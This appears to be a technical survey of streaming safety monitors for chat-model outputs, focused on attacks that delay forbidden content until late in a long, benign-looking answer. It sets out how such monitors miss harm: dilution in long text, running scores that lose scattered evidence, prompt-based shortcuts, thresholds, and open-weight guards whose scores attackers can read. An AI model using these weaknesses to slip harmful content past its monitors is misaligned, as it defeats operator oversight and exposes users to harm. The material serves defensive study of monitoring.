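# Attacks that delay harmful content deep into long, benign-looking responses

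## How a response is checked while it is being written

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies behind them generally add a safety monitor, another program that scores the conversation for content the company forbids, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and can cut an answer off. Most assistants display an answer while the model is still producing it, so the monitor has to decide from unfinished text. Attacks that delay harmful content exploit this by making the answer start with a long stretch of ordinary material, so the forbidden part arrives late or takes up very little of the whole.

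### Streaming

To produce a token, the model takes the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one. It appends that token and repeats the process. A monitor checking the hundredth token cannot check the nine-hundredth, because it does not exist yet. Streaming means sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers, shows a joke reaching the application as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists". The guide warns that partial text may be harder to moderate. If a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores, they arrive only once the output is complete.

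A score that arrives after the response is displayed can still prompt a review, but the user may already have read or copied the text, even if the application then wipes it from the screen. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, gives this as a reason for monitoring during generation and describes a monitor for streamed output. Operators can also check text before they release it. The default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* checks a chunk at a time, while *ADTGuard* (2026), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, checks token by token.

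Suppose a user asks for a complete guide to a Sunday roast, and the model writes thirty paragraphs of 100 words each. Twenty-nine are about cooking. The other, the "forbidden paragraph", is a placeholder for whatever the operator's policy bans. It may appear anywhere in the response, or its sentences may be scattered among the others. The onset is the start of the earliest span that makes the response harmful. If the forbidden paragraph comes sixteenth, the user reads 1,500 words about cooking before the onset. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset and the monitor's alarm. The user receives all of these tokens unless the operator holds text back.

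### Three ways to run a guard

A guard is a separate classifier that classifies a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. The simplest approach is to run it once, on the finished response. The guard then has the whole cooking guide as input, including whatever follows a doubtful sentence, but its result comes only after the last token has been generated.

An operator who wants an earlier verdict can run the same guard repeatedly on the prefix, the part of the response produced so far. This takes a lot of compute, because the guard re-encodes the text at each step, and it gives fragments to a classifier trained on complete texts. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting loss in performance on a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs. They compared both arrangements with their own guard, which scores every token and which they trained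 on word-level and whole-response labels. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 combines precision (the share of items given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have the label that get it).

| Base model | Guard on the full response | Same guard rerun on each prefix | Token-level guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
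| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The rerun guard's main problem was false alarms. At 7B, the largest size, it caught 98% of harmful responses but let through only 63% of harmless ones. The token-level guard's lead over the full-response guard at that size deserves less weight, because the 7B full-response guard did worse than the smaller versions, which suggests a poor training run.

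Li and colleagues also report that their token-level guard needed only the first 18% of a response on average. That figure comes from data in which about a third of the words in harmful responses are labeled harmful, and those words are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. Detecting a single harmful paragraph among thirty is much harder.

A streaming guard scores a response as it is written and can stop it midway. The purest case is a token-level guard, which checks each new token. In the formal definition in *FreoStream* (2026), the guard receives the user's query, the earlier tokens and the new token at step *t*, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The first "unsafe" blocks the rest of the response. These checks can be fast. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use a small model whose internal state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so a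 single pass yields a verdict for every prefix. They report 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one graphics processor moderates 64 responses at once.

A token-level guard cannot see the rest of the sentence it is checking. Lenin and colleagues point out that a clause that begins to explain how to make a compound can turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. According to *FreoStream*, the missing future text causes guards both to block sensitive but harmless answers and to miss attacks. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that guards trained at the token level may also react to isolated keywords. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking whole sentences while the model keeps writing.

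### What the monitor reads

A prompt-only guard judges the request before the model writes anything. For the roast, it receives an innocent request and passes it, and nothing later in the answer can change that decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of monitoring, so its results apply to streamed answers only by analogy.

An output-only guard reads the response without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) paired a streaming guard of this type with a prompt-only one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that got past the pair, some of which used wording that looks innocent without the question. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the growing response together. Red-teamers,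 whom the company pays to attack the system, found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the new design and 13 in 695,000 against the old. That is about half the rate, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in the new design.

All these guards are themselves language models, and running them costs money. A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes to produce the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Their production system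 uses both: a probe scores every exchange and passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to a guard.

Some probes score each position separately, and others carry a running memory from token to token. *PGuard* offers both, and its memory variants did better at classifying whole responses. The memoryless variant still has some context, because the model's activations at any position already reflect the earlier text. *Undercurrent* (2026), which covers probes on live traffic, requires that a probe with memory receive activations in token order and that nothing leak between concurrent conversations. It also distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a response, from asynchronous ones, which only observe.

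### Thresholds, errors and latching

The monitor scores whatever it reads, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces the false-negative rate, the share of harmful items the monitor misses, but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues, designed to prioritize robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with a different policy added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

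Li and colleagues also trade some recall for higher precision by waiting for *k* harmful tokens before stopping the response. As *k* increased from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

Error rates from different settings are hard to compare. Lenin and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.3% and a false-negative rate of 19.5% on six public benchmarks, which contain many borderline answers. Cunningham and colleagues' production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, but that traffic was nearly all ordinary, and the policy covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

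Checking a response as it streams adds timing errors: a guard can flag the start of a response that would have stayed harmless, or flag a harmful one only after the user has received the harmful text. Streaming also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering the guard. A 100-token reply would then trigger it about 1% of the time, and the roast guide, at about 4,000 tokens, about 33% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, but long answers would still trigger more false alarms, which pushes operators to require more evidence before stopping them.

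One alarm is enough because streaming guards latch, meaning that an alarm stays raised even if the text that follows is harmless. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the token scores and τ is the threshold, the guard stops at the first *t* for which *p*ₜ ≥ τ. This is the same as comparing τ with the highest score so far, which never falls. Sharma and colleagues built this running maximum into training, reasoning that a decision to stop cannot be retracted.

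Latching only keeps an alarm on after a score has crossed the threshold. A score just under the threshold leaves no trace in the latch, so any build-up of weaker evidence depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many token scores into one decision. Latching also doesn't help detect harm that comes late, because the score still has to cross the threshold after a long stretch of benign text.

The guard's signal to stop must also reach the part of the system that sends the text. In the red-teaming of the prototype, one report appeared to show a completely successful attack, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a deployment error that let through up to 128 tokens after the guard had been triggered.

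### Three ways to miss the forbidden paragraph

In a delayed-harm attack, harmful content follows a long harmless stretch of text, as when the forbidden paragraph comes last in a response. If a monitor misses that paragraph, the question is whether it would have caught the same paragraph at the start. Lenin and colleagues track these "late-onset" attacks as a separate class. They test whether the monitor still follows the text after a long harmless opening, and whether that opening can use up the monitor's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

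Dilution is the weakening of the harmful signal as harmful content makes up a smaller share of the text, whether that content sits in one short passage or in scattered sentences. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful samples inside harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 guards on the result. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful samples at a total length of 256 words and 25% at about 32,000 words.

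When a guard checks a response as it is being written, the position of a forbidden paragraph is hard to separate from its share of the text. In the finished roast guide, the paragraph is one-thirtieth of the text wherever it sits. A streaming guard has only the text written so far, so when the forbidden paragraph ends, it makes up 100% of that text if it comes first, about 6% if it comes sixteenth and 3% if it comes last. A longer lead-in therefore both delays and dilutes the harm, and an experiment that varies only the lead-in cannot show which of the two effects defeated the guard.

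Lost evidence is a fault in how the monitor combines token scores. Many monitors keep a running score, such as a moving average that gives older tokens less and less weight. If the forbidden sentences are several recipes apart, each may raise the running score slightly, and the recipes in between may lower it again before the next one. The monitor could then fail to flag the response even if every token score were accurate.

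Harmful content can appear late in a response even without an attacker. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

### Attacks that only look similar

In multi-turn escalation, the user moves towards the forbidden subject one message at a time, so the evidence is spread across many exchanges, whereas the roast has one question and one answer. Sharma and colleagues saw their red-teamers try escalation, and Kramár and colleagues test multi-turn conversations as a separate category.

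Encoded output disguises the harmful words with a cipher, a metaphor or a code name, which tends to make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The harmful paragraph in a delayed attack is in plain language and is hidden only by the text around it, so a competent guard that read it alone would flag it.

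Attackers can pad the prompt with long harmless text or a long run of examples, either to weaken the model's training to refuse or to hide a request from a prompt guard. Dilution can occur in prompts too, and Chen and colleagues test both prompts and responses. But the whole prompt exists before the check begins, so a monitor can make as many passes over it as the operator will pay for.

### What the attacker controls and sees

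The attacker assumed here is a user with ordinary access, who can use the prompt to influence the length, order and format of the answer, and can try again after a failure. The attacker cannot alter the monitor, its threshold or the software that serves the model.

Attackers see the streamed text and where it stops. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a streaming classifier intervenes, the application receives the partial text, a stop reason of "refusal" and a policy category such as "cyber", but no token scores. It is safest to assume that attackers also know the general design, since Sharma and colleagues described their architecture to the red-teamers and told them which of their first answers had met the standard for success.

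The assumption that attackers cannot see the guard's scores is the weakest of these. Lenin and colleagues publish their guard's weights, so anyone can run a copy and read its score at every token. An operator who deploys that guard unchanged should expect attackers to have done so.

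## Where harm begins in a response

Safety datasets usually give each response one label, harmful or harmless. That is enough to train a guard that reads finished answers. A streaming guard also needs to learn where the harm starts, because the first half of a harmful answer may contain nothing wrong. Lenin and colleagues record this onset to the exact character in each harmful response, using the guard's policy to define what counts as harmful. The onset is at character zero if an answer opens with a forbidden procedure, but if the answer first restates the question and adds a warning, the onset is where the procedure starts.

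### A label for every prefix

Suppose the onset of a harmful response falls in token *o*. The label for the prefix that ends at token *t* is then:

*y*ₜ = 0 if *t* < *o*, and *y*ₜ = 1 if *t* ≥ *o*

Every prefix of a harmless response is labeled 0. In a harmful response, the harmful label starts at the first harmful token, even if the harm begins partway through that token, so the guard learns to raise an alarm there.

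If the forbidden paragraph comes sixteenth in the roast guide, the first 1,500 words get 0 and the remaining 1,500 get 1. The fourteen cooking paragraphs at the end also get 1 because the label describes everything the user has received so far, including the forbidden paragraph. Li, Sheng and colleagues instead label each word separately, marking the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. A closing remark about gravy is therefore harmless in their dataset but harmful under the onset rule, so token-level accuracy measures different things for the two guards.

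It takes less work to copy the label of the finished response onto all its prefixes. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that this marks neutral openers such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer. It also means that if two roast guides shared their first 1,000 words and only one later turned harmful, those words would get opposite labels. The onset rule labels them 0 in both guides.

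### Hard cases

A response may begin with a refusal and then explain how the requested act is generally done. Lenin and colleagues label text by its content alone, so they treat the refusal as harmless, the response as a whole as harmful, and the start of the explanation as the onset of harm.

A caveat followed by a procedure should work the same way, but the change can be gradual. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows an answer from Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, that first describes the exercise as hypothetical and defensive, then moves on to an imagined experiment on a system's weaknesses, and ends in concrete technical steps. The paper's monitor gives scores between 0.24 and 0.48 during the disclaimer, rising from 0.53 to 0.80 in the middle and staying above 0.9 at the end. The onset would be in the last part under a policy against usable instructions, and in the middle under a stricter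 one. In both cases the definition requires a single character as the onset, but a text like this doesn't support that much precision.

An ambiguous opening, which could still go either way, is harmless by definition, and an alarm there is premature even if the harm arrives ten tokens later. Kavumba and colleagues think a guard should react sooner, so they replace the onset with a forecast. From a given prefix they sample *M* continuations, a safety judge scores each completed response between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the label:

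*v*ₜ = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_M) / *M*

Each prefix has 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If the judge gives 12 of them a 1 and the rest a 0, the prefix is labeled 0.75.

The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. A guard trained only on continuations from Llama 3 8B stopped 93.8% of harmful test responses by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 85.9% for a guard trained only on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B. A forecast also gives little warning when harmful content is delayed until late in a response. If the question is innocent and the answer so far is 1,500 words about cooking, nearly every sampled continuation will also be about cooking, and the label will stay close to 0 until the harmful paragraph begins.

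The definition is hardest to apply when sentences are harmful only in combination. Suppose five sentences scattered through the roast guide are each harmless alone but together add up to the forbidden paragraph. The earliest span that makes the response harmful could be the first of the five, since the harm depends on it. But the response is still harmless at that point, so a guard trained on that label would learn to flag harmless sentences. The onset could instead be placed at the end of the first prefix that is harmful as a whole, which here means the fifth sentence. A guard could learn that label, but the detection delay would be misleading, because an alarm on the fifth sentence would have a delay of almost zero even though the user already has the other four.

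*NExT-Guard* raises a related objection, that all token-level labels are inherently subjective because the harmfulness of a token often depends on distant context. This seems too strong when the harm is in one plain passage, but it is right when the harm is scattered. In that case, choosing between the two onsets is a policy decision that careful reading can't settle.

### Finding the onset

Lenin and colleagues used two methods to locate where harm begins. For their first corpus, a judge model read each harmful response and quoted the first span that made it unsafe. A program then found the quote's position in the response. If two judges disagreed, the response was marked as contested and left out of the training signal. This method works on any existing text, but a judge that has read the whole response may label an opening unsafe even though it was still harmless when the user received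 it.

For their second corpus, the developers generated a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately and joined them, so they knew exactly where one ended and the other began. Of the 53,282 harmful responses in this corpus, 27,280 (51.2%) begin with harmless text. The harmful piece may itself start with a few neutral words, so the harm may begin slightly after the join. This method also makes the responses less realistic, because the developers choose how long the opening is and how abruptly the text turns harmful.

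The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, infers the onset from what language models would write next. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, needed token labels for its streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and had only whole-response labels. For each harmful response, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the response after every token, which gives one prefix per token.
2. Have several language models continue each prefix to a complete response, several times over.
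3. Classify the completed responses with a guard that reads full text. The prefix fails if at least 85% of them come out as unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy.
4. Show each failed prefix to a large model, which judges only the text in front of it and must not guess what comes next.
5. Take the first prefix that fails both tests. Its last token is the boundary, and that token and all later ones get the label of the whole response.

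The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot. With 20 continuations per prefix, 17 would have to be harmful. Step 4 is needed because language models sometimes drift into harmful text regardless of the prefix, and with sampling alone, that harm would be wrongly attributed to the prefix.

The procedure handles most of the hard cases sensibly. An opening refusal mostly leads to more refusal, so it passes step 3. An ambiguous opening may fail step 3, but the judge in step 4 should clear it. Kavumba and colleagues do the opposite with the same kind of sampling, keeping the forecast and dropping the boundary. When harm is scattered, the judge rereads the whole prefix each time and can put the boundary where the parts together become harmful, if it detects the connection. The drawback is the amount of computation. At 20 continuations per prefix, a 1,000-token response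 would need 20,000 continuations.

To compare these boundaries with human judgment, the Qwen Team asked annotators to mark the earliest sentence in which a response becomes unsafe or controversial, because annotators agree poorly about single tokens. After discarding inconsistent cases, the team had 813 responses, and the guard's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of them. Kavumba and colleagues, who reused the set, report that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of cases, so a monitor that raised its alarm at the start of every response, without reading anything, would have scored about 91%. The 86% is therefore weak evidence that the guard can find where harm begins, and almost no evidence about whether it can do so when harm begins late.

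In *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the first token with explicitly risky content in each of 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the guard from Li, Sheng and colleagues both tended to flag the response before that token. The paper attributes this to overfitting on keywords, but some of the gap may come from the marking rule, since a sentence usually starts several words before its first explicit term.

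These datasets also leave out many of the difficult responses. Lenin and colleagues excluded contested cases from training, the Qwen Team dropped inconsistent ones, and *NExT-Guard* chose responses whose harmful spans were easy to locate. Li, Sheng and colleagues kept a harmful response only if a language model marked at least one of its sentences as harmful, and their harmful total fell from 14,064 at collection to 12,837 in the final dataset. The missing 9% may be labeling errors, or they may include responses whose harm was not in any single sentence. Published figures on when harm begins therefore mostly describe responses where people or models could agree on the starting point.

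### Two counts of where harm starts

Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the 144,721 harmful responses in their first corpus were harmful from the first token, while the other 3,122 began with harmless text. By contrast, when Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model, Kimi-K2, pick out the first harmful word in each response, it was among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of samples. The 813 responses from the Qwen Team provide a third measurement.

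| Source | What marks the start of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenin and colleagues, first corpus | First harmful span, quoted by a judge model | 97.8% start at the first token |
| Qwen Team, counted by Kavumba and colleagues | First harmful sentence, marked by people | 91% start in the first sentence |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | First harmful word, picked by Kimi-K2 | 1.25% start in the first ten positions |

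Much of the conflict could come from whether harm is located by span, sentence or word. For example, an answer might begin "Sure, here is a simple step-by-step guide to making the forbidden item." A judge asked for the first harmful span could well quote the whole sentence, which puts the onset at the first token. An annotator would mark the first sentence. A model used to find the first harmful word would probably pick "forbidden", the eleventh word, which falls just outside the first ten. All three rows of the table could therefore describe this one answer. Kavumba and colleagues noticed that the marked sentence in the Qwen data typically begins with neutral words, so they judge a guard's timing from the end of that sentence.

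The choice of unit explains a shift of perhaps one or two dozen words, but not an onset hundreds of tokens in. Li, Wu and colleagues report that harm begins after the first ten positions in most of their samples, in ranges that run from 10–49 up to 1,000 and beyond. If many of the samples are in the upper ranges, the responses themselves must differ.

Where harm begins probably depends on the kind of model that wrote the response. Lenin and colleagues got their compliant harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, and they note that such models tend to start answering immediately. Li, Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from the answers of ten open models tuned to follow instructions, and the Qwen3-8B example shows that such a model can write a disclaimer before the harmful content. They do not say which dataset or how many responses the 1.25% covers, but if it comes from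 that benchmark, long preambles are to be expected. The Qwen Team reports that safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe output, so it used base models, which have had no such training, to write unsafe examples for its guards.

The prompts probably have an effect in the same direction. Li, Wu and colleagues chose theirs from safety benchmarks partly because they are adversarial, and a request with a fictional or professional setting invites an answer that sets the scene first. Lenin and colleagues drew the prompts for their first corpus from a pool organized by policy category, where more of the requests may be direct. Neither group varied the prompts while holding the models fixed, so the separate effects of prompts and models are unknown.

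Both counts also rest on unchecked labels. Li, Sheng and colleagues had earlier asked a strong language model to pick out harmful words, but abandoned the method as unreliable after comparing the results by hand. Kimi-K2 performed much the same task, though it is a different model and the dataset was different. In the first corpus of Lenin and colleagues, 33,431 responses partly refuse and partly comply. If one of these refused first and then gave harmful content, its onset should come after the first token, yet only 3,122 responses in the whole corpus have a late onset. Perhaps most of the mixed responses complied only with something harmless. The judges may also have sometimes included the refusal in the quoted span, in which case 2.2% is too low.

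Data from Li, Sheng and colleagues gives a rough idea of what lies between the two counts. Harmful answers to harmful prompts in their dataset average 21 sentences and about 416 words, and 46% of the sentences are harmful. An answer with harm throughout has an early onset, so the even spread of harmful words in these answers doesn't show that harm often starts late. If harmful sentences fell at random, the first sentence would be harmful 46% of the time, and the first five would all be harmless about 5% of the time. Harmful sentences probably cluster, so long harmless lead-ins would be somewhat more common than that. But a lead-in of 1,500 words is more than three times the length of the average answer.

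So a short harmless opening is probably normal when a safety-trained model gives a harmful response, but rare when a compliant model answers a direct request. The count from Li, Wu and colleagues does not apply to the roast guide, since ten tokens is about half a sentence. Harmful answers to innocent questions are even rarer, making up 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses in the data from Li, Sheng and colleagues.

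None of these collections is a sample of real traffic, so the rate of delayed harm among ordinary users remains unknown. That rate matters less for attacks, because the attacker tries to choose where the harm begins. The counts do affect training, since a guard trained on the first corpus of Lenin and colleagues gets about 45 answers that are harmful from the first token for every one that turns harmful later.

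## Guards that judge the question instead of the answer

When nearly every harmful answer in the training data is harmful from its first token, a guard can learn to classify answers from the question alone. Under the onset rule, every token in such an answer is labeled 1, and every token in a harmless answer is labeled 0. The label almost never changes partway through, so training does little to teach the guard to detect a change. If the question predicts the label well, the guard can set a score before the answer begins and keep it to the end.

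This prompt shortcut causes two kinds of error. The guard flags refusals of harmful-sounding questions, and it misses harmful content that appears late in the answer to an innocent question. In the second case, as with the roast guide, the score starts low and stays low.

### How much the question gives away

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer the same 6,000 prompts. A language model judged 3.66% of the 41,944 usable answers to be harmful. The researchers trained five guards on questions and answers together, then tested them with and without the answers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect guard and about 0.04 here for one that guesses at random. Four of the guards scored between 0.38 and 0.51 when they saw only the question, and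 between 0.65 and 0.71 when they also saw the answer.

The fifth guard, built on Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored 0.885 with the answer and 0.052 without it. It had learned to rely almost entirely on the answer, so guards trained on the same data can differ in whether they rely on the question.

Questions are still an unreliable guide to what a model will write. Of the 509 prompts that received a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 received one from all seven. The prompts' labels, "malicious" or "benign", matched the answers' labels in just 50.46% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from how "malicious" was defined, because many prompts with that label were attempts to override a model's instructions and contained no harmful request.

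FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs from Li, Sheng and colleagues, gives a sense of how well a guard can score by judging only the prompt. It has 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts and only 160 to harmless ones. Its harmless answers split into 6,091 to harmful prompts and 10,154 to harmless ones. The first row of this table, calculated from those counts, shows how a rule would score if it flagged every answer to a harmful prompt and passed everything else. The other two rows show the measured results of the 7B guards on a test set with a tenth of the data.

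| | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers passed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer to a harmful prompt | 98.8% | 62.5% | 78.3 |
| Full-response guard rerun on each prefix | 98.4% | 63.2% | 78.6 |
| Token-level guard | 97.2% | 97.7% | 97.5 |

The rerun guard's error rates almost exactly match the rule's. This could be a coincidence, since Li and colleagues do not break the errors down by type of prompt, and a guard can also pick up the subject from an answer's opening words. But we would expect this match if a guard trained on complete texts relies on the subject of the conversation when given only a fragment.

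### The matched pairs

On most benchmarks, a guard can score well by judging only the question, because the question's harmfulness usually matches the right verdict. Lenin and colleagues built a test of 332 answer pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't help the guard tell them apart. One answer turns harmful partway through, while its "twin" stays harmless. A guard handles the pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and passes the twin.

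They ran this test on their base guard, a model with 0.8 billion parameters trained only on their first corpus, where 97.8% of harmful answers are harmful from the start. It handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly, flagging only the harmful answer. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%, and never flagged only the harmless answer.

Lenin and colleagues emphasize that last result, arguing that a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, so one that never does must be deciding from the prompt. This argument is weak, because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. The base guard told the twins apart in 46 pairs and was right every time, so it must have been reading the answers to some extent. The better evidence for the shortcut is that it gave both twins the same verdict in 86% of pairs.

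The timing of the alarms also suggests that the guard judges the question. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. The pair score does not penalize early alarms, so the guard may have got even some of the 13.9% right for the wrong reason. Lenin and colleagues also tested an intermediate version of the guard on public benchmarks, where 37.4% of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, its score was 0.59 on the harmless answers it falsely flagged and 0.24 on those it passed. One token reveals little about an answer, so most of that gap must come from the prompt.

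The guard raises an alarm 40 tokens early only if the question triggers it, though an operator might still count that as a success because the user never sees the harmful part. The pairs that matter most for delayed harm are the 40.4% where the guard flagged neither answer, because neither the question nor the harmful text triggered it.

### Twins, onsets and weights

To reduce false alarms on sensitive subjects, Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding harmful answers to match. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. Apparently the guard was still judging answers by their subject, but now treated whole subjects as safe.

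Their corrective corpus of 106,043 answers therefore pairs every harmless answer with a harmful one. Both answer the same prompt in similar words and at similar length, but only the harmful one gives real help towards something harmful. A separate judge model checks both labels before a pair is added to the corpus.

The same model has to write both members of a matched pair. In an early version of the corpus, different models wrote them, and the guard's accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, while its F1 on public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the guard learning to recognize each model's style. A high score on matched pairs is therefore not enough to show that a guard detects harm.

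About half of the harmful twins are the joined answers described earlier, which open harmlessly and turn harmful at a known point. The guard cannot predict this change of label from the prompt.

Training also puts extra weight on the tokens around that change. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is a weighted average over tokens:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · CE(*y*ₜ, *p*ₜ) / Σ *w*ₜ

Here CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score *p*ₜ moves away from the label *y*ₜ. The weight *w*ₜ is λ for tokens within 16 positions of the onset and 1 for all others. Lenin and colleagues set λ to 5 for the first corpus and 3 for the corrective one, where answers that turn harmful midway are 23 times as common. In a 500-token answer with its onset in the middle, the 33 tokens around the onset would make up 6.6% of the total weight if all tokens counted equally, and they make up 17.5%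 with λ = 3. Answers that are harmful from the first token get no extra weight.

The last step is weight averaging. The developers trained a copy of the base guard on the corrective corpus and then took the mean of the two models, parameter by parameter:

θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective

They did this because the corrective model was worse than the base guard on public benchmarks. In an early round, the corrective model scored 69.1, the base guard scored 72.8, and a guard trained from scratch on both corpora scored 70.7. According to Lenin and colleagues, the corrective model fixed the shortcut but its scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before. Averaging spread the scores out again and kept most of the correction.

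### What the repair gained and what it cost

These benchmark scores are F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the harmful class, averaged over six benchmarks. The released guard scores 83.6 and the base guard 72.8. When the developers chose the released guard's thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, it scored 83.3. That is level with the Qwen Team's 4- and 8-billion-parameter guards that read the whole answer, which score 83.57, and 2.6 points above the team's best streaming guard.

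False positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains came on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, two benchmarks made up mostly of harmless answers, many of them to harmful-sounding questions. On WildGuardTest, the guard flagged 4.9% of harmless answers, down from 14.1%, but missed 30.1% of harmful ones, up slightly from 28.7%. Misses fell on the other five benchmarks. The developers kept the benchmark texts out of training, but they had designed the corrective corpus partly around the guard's errors on these six benchmarks, so the gain partly reflects repairs to failures they had already seen.

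Guards that judge the question are worse at detecting harm that starts late in an answer. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues mixed one corrective model with the base guard in different proportions and tracked onset recall, which measures how often the guard catches an answer that turns harmful partway through.

| Guard | Onset recall | Benchmark F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of base and corrective | 47.6% | 81.0 |
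| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Onset recall rose by about five points for each point of F1 lost. The averaged guard, the kind Lenin and colleagues released, missed just over half of the harmful turns. Its real performance may be worse, because the onset test set came from the same pipeline as the corrective corpus. If answers in both have a similar join between the harmless and harmful pieces, a guard can learn to detect the join. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the test set favors models trained on that corpus. In discussing streaming behavior, they give a matched-pair score only for the base guard, so the improvement on the matched-pair test is unclear.

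The two measures move in opposite directions, so the version with the best benchmark score misses more late harm. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who care more about stopping harm early may prefer a mix closer to the corrective model. Training covered only inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and the developers score the start and end of longer answers in separate windows.

Their multilingual guard has a more basic problem. Its training data covers 17 languages but labels only whole responses, so outside English every harmful answer counts as harmful from its first token, the same condition that produced the shortcut. The guard's F1 of 83.1 on a multilingual benchmark does not rule out the shortcut, because the base English guard also looked passable until it was tested on the matched pairs.

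### Training on words and whole answers together

The token-level guard in the FineHarm table, which Li and colleagues call the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words as well as on whole answers. During training it produces a score for every token and another for the whole response, taken from the last token. The loss has three parts:

*L* = α · *L*_token + (1 − α) · *L*_response + β · *L*_logic

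*L*_token and *L*_response are ordinary penalties for wrong scores, and α and β set the balance. *L*_logic penalizes a contradiction, where the guard scores the response as harmful but none of its tokens:

*L*_logic = −log(1 − *r* + *r* · *m*)

Here *r* is the response score and *m* is the highest token score. When *r* is 0.9, raising *m* from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the penalty from 1.27 to 0.09. After training, Li and colleagues run the guard on token scores alone. The idea is that training makes the token scores partly reflect how such answers tend to end.

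Removing the logic term lowered the 7B guard's macro F1 from 97.5 to 96.1 and its recall on harmful answers from 97.2% to 92.4%. The 1.5B guard's macro F1 fell from 97.9 to 92.5.

This guard cannot be relying on the question alone. More than a third of FineHarm's harmless answers respond to harmful prompts, and the guard passes nearly 98% of all the harmless answers. Li and colleagues also found that the guard attends to turning points, such as a "However" between a warning about poaching and instructions.

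The 7B guard's test result doesn't show whether it would catch a harmful answer to a harmless prompt. FineHarm has 160 such answers, about 16 of them in the test set. The guard missed 2.8% of the harmful answers in that set, or about 36, so it could have missed all 16 and still got the same overall result.

The guard's timing is also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues measured it from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm began. The guard stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. A stop at 10% is prompt if the harm began at 8% but premature if it began at 40%.

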